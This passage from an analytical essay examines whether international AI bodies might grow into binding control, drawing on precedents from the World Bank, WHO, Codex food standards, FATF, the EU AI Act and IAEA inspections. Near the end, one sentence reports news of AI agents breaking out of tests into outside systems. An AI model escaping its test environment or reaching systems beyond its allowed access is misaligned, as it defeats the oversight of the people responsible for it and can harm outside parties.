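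Liu's study helps to decide between these theories because it measures what staff work on, not only what treaties allow. It uses 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu labelled 3,106 advertisements by hand to train a language model, which then sorted the full set by subject. Liu compared organisations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The baseline was 24 bodies, such as an African bureau for animal health, whose work was too remote from AI to be much affected.

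Bodies with no original AI mandate moved into AI only where the largest economy among their members had made it a priority. Climate work followed the same pattern after the 2015 Paris negotiations. When Trump won the 2016 election, bodies in which the United States was the largest economy turned away from climate work.

Liu also interviewed 14 people with experience of 11 organisations. They described senior managers who started new work without instructions, based on guesses about what the most powerful government would focus on next. A senior officer at the International Labour Organization called climate "where the future lies, not these labor issues". One former IMF official said new climate economists were filling posts that would once have gone to traditional macroeconomists.

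This is good evidence that staff often move first, so premise 2 is more than a stereotype. It gives much less support to critics in Washington, because the United States is the largest economy in both the UN and the Network, and its current government opposes international AI governance. If Liu's pattern holds, ambitious managers in those bodies should now be steering away from AI governance. They may find other backers, as the UN Panel did for its first report. Liu assumes one leading state per body in the tests and leaves the effect of several powerful members to later research.

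So far, even after the rise that followed ChatGPT, AI has taken up well under one per cent of the work described in the average job advertisement. An advertisement also describes what a new employee will do, rather than what the organisation can order anyone else to do.

### Fifty years of staff numbers

*Staff growth in international organizations*, by Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007), is the best-known statistical test of the principal-agent account. They collected staff figures for 27 organisations between 1950 and 2001. On average, staff grew by 3.2 per cent a year and the number of member states by 2.5 per cent. They interpret the faster growth in staff as a possible sign of weak control.

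The working paper's main regression uses 817 yearly observations and allows for differences in tasks as far as the data permit. A 10 per cent increase in members was associated with roughly 14 per cent more staff. But both membership and staff numbers rose for most of the half-century, and two rising series can look connected when neither drives the other. Allowing for earlier staff levels reduced the 14 per cent to about 8, which is less than proportional. The working paper acknowledges that the more-than-proportional increase appears only when the common trend is left in the data.

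Among the 22 organisations with long enough records, average staff growth fell from 4.6 per cent a year to 1.2 per cent around 1985. The working paper attributes most of the slowdown to the United States. The US cut its payments to the UN, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization, and left the UN's education and science agency for almost two decades. The table gives the working paper's figures for five bodies.

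| | Staff in first year | Staff in 1985 | Staff in last year | Yearly growth before 1985 | Yearly growth after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 433 (1953) | 5,700 | 6,800 (1998) | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| IMF | 444 (1950) | 1,646 | 2,976 (2001) | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| European Community/Union | 9,026 (1968) | 19,781 | 30,777 (2000) | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| World Health Organization | 2,655 (1963) | 4,477 | 4,000 (1999) | 2.4% | −0.8% |
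| FAO | 4,096 (1963) | 6,951 | 4,072 (1999) | 2.4% | −3.7% |

The FAO had slightly fewer staff in 1999 than in 1963, although it had gained 69 member states. The study also found that staff numbers tended to be lower when the United States paid a large share of the budget and had a Republican president. It treats this as evidence of a principal-agent problem, because control depended on a major funder motivated to exercise it. But this is also evidence that such a funder can regain control, which is a problem for premise 3.

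Staff numbers don't show why a body hired people. The UN refugee agency's staff grew fastest of all, at 6.9 per cent a year from 1986 to 2000, a period that included the wars in Yugoslavia and the Rwandan genocide. The International Atomic Energy Agency tripled its staff between 1964 and 2000, after governments had given it the job of checking compliance with treaties. Vaubel and colleagues tried to separate growth that members wanted from growth that members failed to prevent, but for most organisations the researchers had only a rough indicator of the year in which a new task began, or none.

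### Measures of formal authority

In *From Scoring to Aggregation*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) measured the powers of 76 organisations directly, scoring each for every year it existed from 1950 to 2010. They used two scales, each from 0 to 1. "Delegation" is authority that states hand to people who don't take their orders, such as a secretariat or a court. "Pooling" is authority that states exercise together, for example when a majority vote binds the minority.

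Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35, with most of the increase after 1992. The rise in delegation is about the same as the effect of replacing occasional arbitration between states with a permanent tribunal that hears private complaints and can authorise retaliation. In the full sample, 44 organisations gained delegated authority, five lost some and 27 did not change.

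International bodies do tend to gain authority on average. But if mission creep is at work, bodies that already have more independence should also use it to get still more. Hooghe and colleagues found almost no link between how much authority a body had and how much its authority changed, and concluded that delegation "does not appear to feed on itself".

They also found that governments keep the power to make final decisions. Secretariats often help to set the agenda, but only two in the dataset ever took final decisions. One was the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, between 1952 and 1967. The other is the Commonwealth's secretariat, which since 2004 has decided what to do about members that fail to pay.

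These scores record formal rules, which member states normally have to approve, so most of the increases they show must be deliberate upgrades. They barely capture informal growth. Liu notes that the formal scope of the World Health Organization has stayed nearly constant for decades on this kind of measure, while its staff have taken up subjects such as climate finance. Together, the two datasets suggest that staff can often take up new subjects on their own, but usually need governments' consent to expand what they can require others to do.

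A body's design also affects how far its role is likely to expand. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) distinguishes general-purpose organisations, which have open-ended aims and members with a good deal in common, from task-specific ones, which have a narrow job and admit whoever shares the problem. It argues that a sense of community makes it easier to take on new policies (*Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”*, 2019). The UN Panel has a narrow job and members with little in common, so on this theory its role should expand slowly. The Network has a looser founding text and ten members with more in common, so it is more likely than the Panel to take on new subjects.

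### The World Bank

Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, did much to popularise the phrase "mission creep" as a criticism of international bodies. Her essay *The World Bank's Mission Creep*, published in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 2001, applied it to the Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development. According to a 2002 article by Ken Ringle, reproduced by Global Policy Forum, she argued that the Bank had adopted "an unachievable vision" of conquering world poverty and taken on so many subjects that nobody could manage it. She also said that its work on health and education overlapped with that of other agencies, and she wanted it to go "back to basics". In 2006 she proposed closing its main lending arm.

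The Bank began in the 1940s by financing reconstruction, and then roads, dams and power stations. By 2001 its staff were also working on schools, disease, the environment, corruption and legal reform. Rueger, in *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster*, connects this spread with what the Bank learned from carrying out its original economic mission, an account close to Barnett and Finnemore's.

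The idea that international bodies seek larger budgets fits the World Bank's early decades well. Martin Wolf, an economist who worked at the Bank in the 1970s, argues in The Globalist's *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank* (2004) that it was committed to lending almost regardless of conditions in the borrowing country, because money was what it had to offer. He thinks Robert McNamara, its president from 1968, made this worse. McNamara set out to double lending in five years and turned the Bank towards rural poverty. The working paper by Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu cites Vaubel's earlier finding that lending by the Bank's fund for the poorest countries tended to speed up shortly before donors were due to refill it.

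But shareholders asked for many of the tasks that Einhorn's phrase covers. Member governments created the fund for the poorest countries in 1960, under a separate agreement. In 1989 the US Congress told the American director on the Bank's board not to support projects with serious environmental effects unless the Bank had first assessed those effects, and the Bank hired environmental staff. In the late 1990s the leaders of the largest economies pressed the Bank to forgive poor countries' debts. Donors added demands whenever they refilled the fund.

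Corruption is a better example of mission creep. The Bank's founding articles forbid it to interfere in members' politics, and for decades its staff treated bribery as politics. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, declared corruption an economic problem and put the Bank to work on it. He acted before the board did, by redefining the problem, much as Barnett and Finnemore would expect. The board, where governments vote, could have refused, but it endorsed an anti-corruption strategy the following year. The US government, the Bank's largest shareholder, picks its president by custom and had chosen both McNamara and Wolfensohn.

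The timing does not fit the budget theory either. Between 1985 and 1998, the Bank took on more subjects, but its staff grew by only 1.4 per cent a year. Much of the expansion Einhorn described seems to have come from members adding tasks and seldom removing any, with energetic presidents choosing some of the additions. Governments had the votes to prevent this and mostly didn't want to. The expansion also gave the Bank no authority over countries that do not borrow, since its leverage comes from conditions on loans.

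### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a clearer case of officials using a power before their rules provided for it. In early 2003, SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, spread from southern China. The International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, relied on governments to report outbreaks, and gave WHO no procedure for warning travellers away from a country.

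WHO officials under Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland did so anyway. On 2 April they advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and China's Guangdong province, and three weeks later they added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. Canadian officials protested angrily, and WHO lifted the Toronto warning within about a week. The warnings were not binding, but they kept many visitors away.

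WHO's staff acted before its members had a chance to refuse, which counts as mission creep. It was a mild case, because member states had asked for a revision of the old regulations in 1995 and had supported WHO's work on outbreak alerts in 2001, so Brundtland had some reason to think they would back her. Niskanen's theory doesn't explain her decision very well, since confronting China and Canada was an unlikely way to seek a larger budget. The officials' belief that they knew what the emergency required explains it better.

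Two years later, in May 2005, the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopted new regulations that cover any disease or other event that might become an international emergency. They allow WHO to act on unofficial reports and the Director-General to declare an emergency and issue "temporary recommendations", including on travel. The members deliberately expanded WHO's powers, writing into law much of what it had improvised. A critic can fairly say that the improvisation made approval more likely, because it is harder to refuse a power once officials have used it in a crisis that ended well.

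But the governments also limited the power they were granting. The regulations define the recommendations as non-binding advice, and each one lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it. Countries could opt out of the regulations altogether. Those that stayed in took on legal duties, such as reporting a possible emergency within 24 hours, but WHO cannot penalise a government that fails to meet them.

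Governments have since ignored WHO when it suited them. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, against WHO's advice. On 30 January 2020, WHO recommended no travel restrictions over the new coronavirus, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. In July 2021, China rejected WHO's plan for a second study of the virus's origins, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

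Trump then ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In between, his administration rejected a set of amendments to the health regulations. Without their largest contributor, the remaining members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than WHO had planned. WHO now has a wider remit than it had in 2002, before its response to SARS, but it still has no means of enforcing it.

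### How far premises 1 to 3 hold

Premise 1 is well supported for bodies that have their own money and offer long careers. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* (2021) connects it to premise 2, noting that such bodies may use their money and staff to gain more power over time. The AI bodies have little of either. Premise 1 is close to false for the Network today. It is weak for the UN Panel, though a regular budget and permanent posts would strengthen it.

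Premise 2 is stronger than people who doubt the critics might expect. Managers at many organisations seek new work without being told to, and the UN has already done this in AI, where one of its advisory bodies proposed both the Panel and the Dialogue. Barnett and Finnemore cite research showing that most new international organisations are now created by existing ones, not by states. A confident critic's figure of 80 per cent for this premise seems defensible for a large UN agency, but it is too high for ten national institutes, whose staff have more to gain at home.

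There is little support for premise 3's claim that states cannot stop a body from enlarging its role. States cut international bodies' budgets in the 1980s, have almost always kept final decisions for themselves, and have disregarded WHO's advice with few consequences. They often choose not to stop a body's growth, as with the World Bank, but in those cases the body grows with their consent.

This answers only part of the critics' worry. A government that objects can usually protect itself, but it may be unable to reverse the expansion of the body's role for everyone else. The United States has left WHO, but the 2005 regulations still apply to the countries that remain. That should satisfy someone concerned about American sovereignty, but not an accelerationist, who also minds if other countries accept rules that slow AI down.

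## When others make voluntary standards compulsory

Governments can usually stop an international body from enlarging its role, but this power protects them less when the role stays the same and someone else makes the body's advice compulsory. Suppose a committee of engineers publishes a recommended design for fire doors. An insurer then refuses to cover buildings without such doors, and a city council copies the design into its building code. Builders now have to follow the recommendation, even though the committee has gained no staff, money or authority.

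This is an example of hardening. It differs from mission creep because the committee kept to its mandate, while the insurer and the council made its voluntary standard compulsory. A government that watched only the committee's budget and powers would have missed the change.

### Food standards and the 1995 trade rules

The UN's food and health agencies set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards, such as limits on pesticide residue on wheat. For three decades governments could adopt a Codex standard or ignore it. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) describes a "gentleman's club" in which countries let standards they disliked pass because they didn't have to follow them.

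Trade negotiators ended this arrangement. They suspected that some governments were using food safety as a pretext to keep out imports, and they needed an outside standard to identify genuine safety rules. Under the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, in force since January 1995, a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. A government may choose stricter protection, but it needs a scientific justification and a risk assessment. An exporting country can demand an explanation if it believes that a rule departs from Codex and is hurting its trade.

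The Codex Alimentarius Commission itself barely changed. At its 1995 session it expected the same budget for the next two years as for the last two, and its members agreed that it should keep its own objectives and procedures. More than a decade later, its secretariat had six professional and seven support staff, according to Pereira's *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*. There is little sign here of a bureaucracy with an interest in its own growth.

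However, the members had lost some control over what counted as a standard. Codex had moved some of its provisions on food quality into advisory appendices, with a notice that governments did not have to accept them. In 1995, delegates noted that a second new trade agreement, on technical barriers, would treat these provisions as standards despite the advisory label. France reserved its position on a group of cereal standards because the WTO might use their optional parts as a reference.

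### The beef hormone case

Most cattle on American feedlots receive growth hormones, and the European Union (then the European Community) has banned meat from such animals since 1989. Both sides wanted Codex's support even before the new trade rules. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* describes an earlier vote on four hormones, which Europe won. Codex thereby accepted, in effect, that regulators could consider whether a farming technology was needed as well as whether it was safe.

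When the issue came back in 1995, Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to postpone it and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the members adopted residue limits for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer said the result cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and hinted that the Community might rethink its participation. Several EU governments, including Britain's, distanced themselves from that remark.

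That October a British minister told Parliament that such limits "are not binding on codex member countries", as Hansard (1995) records. She was right, but three months later the United States began a WTO case against the European ban.

The first panel of judges ruled for the United States in 1997. The trade agreement requires governments to "base" their rules on international standards, and the panel took this to mean that the rules must conform to the standards. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. It held that a rule can be based on a standard while adopting only part of it. The panel's reading would have given Codex's recommendations "obligatory force and effect", and the Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had agreed to this without much clearer wording. The EU still lost, because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment.

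Pereira argues that Codex standards "strip national regulators of their discretion" and that the Appellate Body has made stricter national rules virtually impossible. The EU never lifted its ban, which suggests that this claim goes too far. Because the EU kept the ban, the WTO authorised the United States in July 1999 to impose 100 per cent duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year (USTR, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*). A mixed ruling in 2008 allowed both the duties and the ban to continue. In 2009 the two sides reached a truce under which the EU opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, 2017).

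It is also unclear how much the Codex limits contributed to Europe's defeat. A government needs a risk assessment whether or not Codex has set a standard, and the EU lost on a sixth hormone, for which Codex had no limit. The limits made the European position harder to defend, but the United States might well have won without them.

### How the politics inside Codex changed

Governments increased their involvement in Codex before the courts had settled how much its standards mattered. Veggeland and Borgen found that the committee that writes Codex's general principles drew 62 delegates from 23 countries in 1989 and 193 from 57 in 2001. The number from diplomatic services and from trade, finance and foreign ministries rose from ten to 41. A group of food-exporting countries also began to agree on its positions in advance, as it already did at the WTO.

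By 2012 the members were divided over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States and Brazil wanted a residue limit, which would make it easier to challenge countries that allowed no residue, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes what followed. The EU requested a secret ballot, a procedure its observer had condemned in 1995, and won it by 92 votes to 41. The members then voted 68 to 64 to decide the matter and 69 to 67 to adopt the limit. The American delegation said afterward that votes should be a rare exception.

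Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, warns that majority voting could undermine the legitimacy of the standards. Contested votes are still unusual, though. The same session adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides, apparently without one. A dispute over another drug, zilpaterol, may be more serious, because it shows that once a standard has consequences, governments have a reason to fight over whether the research should be done at all. The EU and others opposed even asking scientists to evaluate zilpaterol, arguing that the EU would block any resulting limit.

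Members could also keep a standard from becoming compulsory by never adopting it. In 1995 they voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for a hormone that raises milk production in cows. IATP, an American farm-policy institute, reported that the United States proposed at a later session to adopt no standard because there was no consensus, and that having no standard left governments much freer to decide for themselves. The limits were still on hold in 2012.

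A government that loses such a vote has little recourse inside Codex. The trade rules treat a standard as adopted once the members as a whole approve it, even if a particular government has refused to accept it. In 2005 Codex abolished the procedure governments used to declare their acceptance, a change that Steve Suppan of the same institute criticised.

### Money laundering rules without a treaty

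National governments negotiated and ratified the agreement that gave Codex standards their force. But the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering, gained similar influence without a treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in Paris in July 1989 as a temporary body of 16 members to study how criminals launder money and suggest countermeasures. The table draws mainly on the anniversary history in FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019).

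| Year | Change | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Temporary study group | G7 leaders |
| 1990 | 40 Recommendations on laws and banking practice | Member governments |
| 1991 | Checks on whether members follow them | Member governments |
| 2000 | Blacklist of "non-cooperative" countries | Member governments, without the consent of those listed |
| 2001 | Terrorist financing added | Member governments, after the September 11 attacks |
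| 2004 | Eight-year renewal, the longest until then | Member governments |
| 2012 | Financing of weapons of mass destruction added | Member governments |
| 2019 | Open-ended mandate | Ministers of member governments |

The first blacklist issued by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) named 15 jurisdictions, including Russia, Israel and the Bahamas. None of them belonged to the FATF or had approved its Recommendations. No law obliged them to comply, but banks in member countries scrutinized business with them more closely or refused it. Most of the listed governments passed the laws the FATF wanted, and by late 2006 the list was empty. The FATF later replaced it with new lists, and its *Annual Report 2018-2019* mentions five additions and one removal in that year. Through its regional affiliates, its standards now reach about 200 jurisdictions.

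The FATF still has little formal power. Its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations and that members decide by consensus. Other institutions make the FATF's standards binding. In March 2019, for example, the UN Security Council turned a FATF principle into binding international law by requiring countries to treat all terrorist financing as a crime.

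The FATF is the best precedent the critics have. Within about a decade of its founding as a temporary study group, it was writing rules that countries outside it could not safely ignore. But it is poor evidence for mission creep, because powerful governments approved each expansion and any of them could have refused. A speech to FATF ministers proposed making the mandate open-ended and having the ministers meet every four years. They made the mandate open-ended but chose to meet every two years, which gave them more oversight than the speech had proposed. They met in Washington under the FATF's American president, Marshall Billingslea, an official in the first Trump administration. He listed the open-ended mandate among the advances of his term.

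For a critic in Washington who puts national sovereignty first, the FATF shows that a powerful member can keep control of a body even as its voluntary standards become compulsory in practice. A critic in the Bahamas, which has no such control, would draw a different lesson.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a milder case. Central bank governors from eleven leading economies founded it in 1974. Its 1988 accord asked large international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries wrote some version of this into their own rules, although the Committee's charter gives its decisions no legal force. Markets and foreign regulators tend to distrust banks that fall short. But the Committee has no blacklist, and large economies depart from its standards when they want to. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU's capital rules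 "materially non-compliant", and the EU suffered no penalty.

### From a shared test to a legal duty in Europe

The International Network's advice on how to test AI models could become compulsory, most directly through the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024.

The Act applies extra duties to the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is one of them. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act leaves the details of those protocols to European technical standards and, until these exist, to a code of practice that the European Commission's AI Office helped to organise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code after its publication in July 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other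 way that it complies with the Act.

Suppose the Network agrees on a method for drawing out a model's best performance at finding software flaws. The AI Office belongs to the Network, and the Act requires it to take international approaches into account when codes of practice are drawn up. A revised code could adopt the method, or European standards bodies could write it into a formal standard. A developer who followed that standard would be presumed to comply, while one who preferred a different method would have to persuade the AI Office that it was good enough. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to examine models itself, and the Commission can restrict or recall them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

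The WTO agreement treats food standards much as the AI Act treats AI standards. Under both, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the rules, while everyone else has to justify their approach. The AI Act has stronger enforcement, because the regulator can act directly against a company, while a WTO case takes years and leads at worst to tariffs.

The Act's duty to evaluate is binding control but not licensing, because a developer does not need permission to release a general-purpose model. The Network can influence what a European test involves, but it has little bearing on whether Europe requires one. The EU adopted the duty before the Network first met, and if the Network dissolved, the duty would remain and the AI Office would take its methods from somewhere else.

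Making the Network's guidance so far compulsory would also impose fairly modest requirements. Codex adopts numerical limits, and a customs laboratory can check whether a piece of beef exceeds them. The Network's guidance has no pass mark, so a regulator could use it to require a company to test in a certain way and keep proper logs, but would have to look elsewhere for a threshold for stopping a release.

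The United States can withhold its agreement from joint guidance, but it can't control how the EU uses the guidance after publication. UK AISI notes that the July 2026 guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document from an American standards agency. The EU could therefore end up requiring American companies to follow an American method. An administration that wants the world to adopt American standards might consider that a success, but an accelerationist would not.

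Trade law is less likely to make the Network's guidance compulsory. The WTO's rules on technical barriers to trade require governments to use relevant international standards, but only those from bodies open to all WTO members. The Network is not open to all of them, so a more open organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization, would probably have to adopt its guidance as a standard first. The rules also cover goods, and it is uncertain whether they apply to an AI model that a company offers as an online service.

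### Whether anyone already cites the Network

No law, public contract or procurement rule appears to cite the Network's guidance so far. This is weak evidence about the future, because the guidance is only five months old. The AI Act and the code of practice both predate it, so neither could have cited it.

A law can also bring in a standard without naming it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI required large developers to explain publicly how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A Texas law passed the same year gives companies a defence if they substantially follow a risk framework from the same American agency, or another "nationally or internationally recognized" one. The Texas wording covers frameworks for managing risk, and the Network's testing guidance is not one. But a judge or regulator looking for accepted practice in testing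 could easily turn to a document that ten governments had endorsed.

The Network's members want that kind of recognition. Their stated aim is to build "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring AI. That phrase appears in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the Network's new name in December 2025, and in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published the following February. The February post also reports that participants could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. A template is probably the easiest thing for a government buyer to copy into a contract, so a detailed one would be a step towards making the standards compulsory. Another early sign would be a growing number of trade officials and diplomats at meetings that used to attract scientists,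 as Veggeland and Borgen found at Codex.

### The case for common methods

Supporters of common methods reply that developers gain from them too. Two institutes that test the same model with different settings can get different scores, and a company may then face contradictory demands from two governments. A shared method lets the company prepare once. Without an international method, developers would usually still face tests, because governments that want them will design their own.

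The food cases strengthen this reply. In the disputes over hormones and ractopamine, exporters used the international standard against governments that wanted stricter rules, so making the standard compulsory restrained regulators more than producers. An AI developer could similarly point to an agreed method when a government demanded a stricter or more unusual test. The AI Act's presumption of compliance already offers some protection of this kind within Europe.

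The money-laundering and banking standards, by contrast, were minimum requirements that governments could exceed. Codex standards restrained regulators because a trade treaty let exporters' governments challenge excessive rules, and no comparable treaty protects AI developers. An accelerationist can add that a cheap, familiar test is politically easier to make compulsory than an expensive one.

How much money developers save depends on whether governments accept one another's results. The WTO agreement obliges an importing country to accept a foreign food safety measure if the exporting country shows that it gives the same protection. The Network's members have made no such promise about AI tests. Until they do, a company could have to go through ten very similar evaluations.

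## When governments deliberately give a body more power

In a deliberate upgrade, member states openly give a body a new task or power. This differs from what happened in 1995, when trade negotiators gave the Codex Alimentarius Commission's food standards legal force without changing the Commission itself. Most people who want international control of AI are publicly asking for a deliberate upgrade.

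If governments see agreed evidence of danger and then strengthen a preparatory body, they have done what supporters of the if-then stance said they would do. Critics can still dislike the result, but blaming the body for it would be odd. The disagreement is then about premise 5, the claim that control is worse than the risks it addresses.

### The ratchet argument

Critics can answer that governments choose badly in emergencies and then keep what they chose. The American economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew through two world wars and the Depression. In his account, a crisis makes the public demand action, and officials take powers they would not have been granted before it. When the crisis ends, they give up only some of these powers, so the government starts the next crisis with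 more power than it had before the last one. Higgs compared this process to a ratchet, which turns only one way.

Old emergency laws can also serve new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to restrict business with Germany and its allies. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the United States, although the country was at peace. Higgs thought crises change opinion too, because people who have lived under emergency controls find the next set less strange.

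In the AI version, a frightening incident puts leaders under pressure to act within days. A preparatory body already has staff, a name and perhaps a draft plan, so they give it the job. The leaders consent, but they are choosing from a short list of options, and the options on it depend partly on the body already existing. This argument is stronger than mission creep because it doesn't assume that officials are ambitious and is consistent with states remaining in charge.

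Supporters can reply that governments acting under pressure still consent. Governments write many of their safety laws after disasters, and a minister can refuse an upgrade or attach an end date. Higgs also studied a national government, which can tax and conscript citizens whether or not each of them agrees, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. Upgrading a body by treaty therefore requires many governments to agree separately, and the slower ones will decide after the panic has faded.

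### Nuclear inspections before 1991

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy included licensing. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed a UN authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and have the power to "control, inspect, and license" all the others. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and it was never adopted.

Governments settled for much less eleven years later. Under its statute, which took effect in July 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. The agency could inspect material it had supplied, and other material if the countries concerned asked it to. The statute gave inspectors wide rights of access, but only in places where a government had already accepted inspection.

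The IAEA's founders wrote inspection into its statute, along with a procedure for reporting violations to the UN Security Council, so it was never a purely preparatory body. The UN Panel on AI and the International Network have nothing similar. An AI body would therefore need to gain more new powers than the IAEA did to exercise binding control.

The IAEA's power grew most with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks, called comprehensive safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept these checks.

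Under comprehensive safeguards, a government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the declaration with operators' records, weigh and measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. They aim to notice the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

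About 50 governments negotiated the model agreement for these checks in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries, wanted to protect commercial secrets and keep inspections cheap. The final agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. Inspectors could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice they spent the next two decades checking what governments had chosen to declare.

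### Iraq's hidden programme and the 1997 protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha about twice a year without finding a violation. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the agency far wider powers in Iraq. Inspectors then found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha near the ones they had been visiting.

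The agency's staff wanted to look for undeclared activity in other countries too. Some of the measures they proposed, such as wiping surfaces for traces of enriched uranium in places inspectors could already enter, seemed to fall within existing agreements. In 1995 the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, approved a plan to begin using these measures. The staff had to ask for new legal authority to use the others.

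Around 70 governments took part in negotiating the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Governments also limited these rights. They can restrict what an inspector sees to protect commercial secrets, and the agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything they declare.

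Each country decides whether to adopt the protocol. More than 140 have done so, while Brazil and Egypt have long declined. The United States signed its own version in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. That version lets the United States exclude anything that touches on national security.

| Period | What the agency or its head sought | What states decided | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
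| 1957 | Nothing, since it did not yet exist | Inspections of supplied material, or where a state asks | Any country that has not agreed |
| 1970–1971 | A workable inspection system under the NPT | Checks on all declared peaceful material in non-nuclear states | The nuclear powers' weapons programmes; in practice, undeclared sites |
| 1991–1997 | More information and wider access | An additional protocol that each state may accept or refuse | Wider access in countries that refuse |
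| 2011 | Safety reviews of reactors chosen at random | Reviews when a country invites them | Compulsory safety inspections |

Some of this fits the ratchet argument. A shock in one country led to wider inspections in many others, and those inspections continued after the shock had passed. The Security Council formally ended the special powers in Iraq in 2007, but a weaker form of them remains in the Additional Protocol. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

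But governments adopted the Additional Protocol slowly. The Board approved it six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and the United States took nearly twelve more to bring its own version into force. Governments had time to negotiate, and those that disliked the outcome were free to stay out, though doing so may put them at a disadvantage because countries that export nuclear technology can favour customers with stronger inspections.

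The aftermath of the Fukushima accident in 2011 is harder for the ratchet argument to explain. A crisis gives a body's leaders a chance to seek more power, but they still need member states' votes. After the accident, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that international experts review reactors picked at random, about one in ten over three years. The request was modest and the timing was favorable, but member states made the reviews voluntary and by invitation.

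### What the IAEA still cannot do

National regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, license reactors. The IAEA publishes safety standards, which many countries copy into law, and sends experts to review a plant when its government invites them. It does not license reactors, and it cannot close one or fine the company that runs it.

Its inspectors can't force their way in either. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, but the government refused, and the Board could only report this to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Member states have also limited the agency's funding. From the mid-1980s until 2003 they allowed its regular budget almost no growth after inflation, even as they gave it more to inspect.

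The IAEA, the best-known upgrade of an international technical body, counts against the critics on premise 4, that growth ends in licensing. After almost seventy years, it has less authority over nuclear power than Baruch proposed before it existed. Its history is less reassuring for someone with the sovereignty-first view, because the NPT's inspection duties are binding international rules on the states that joined, and the Security Council has punished violators with sanctions. The states that joined gave up some freedom of action, although they could have refused to sign the treaty.

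### The September 2026 Call for control

The leaders of Norway and Finland published the most developed plan for upgrading international AI governance on 21 September 2026, a few weeks after news that AI agents had broken out of tests and into outside systems. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests, each to a different group.

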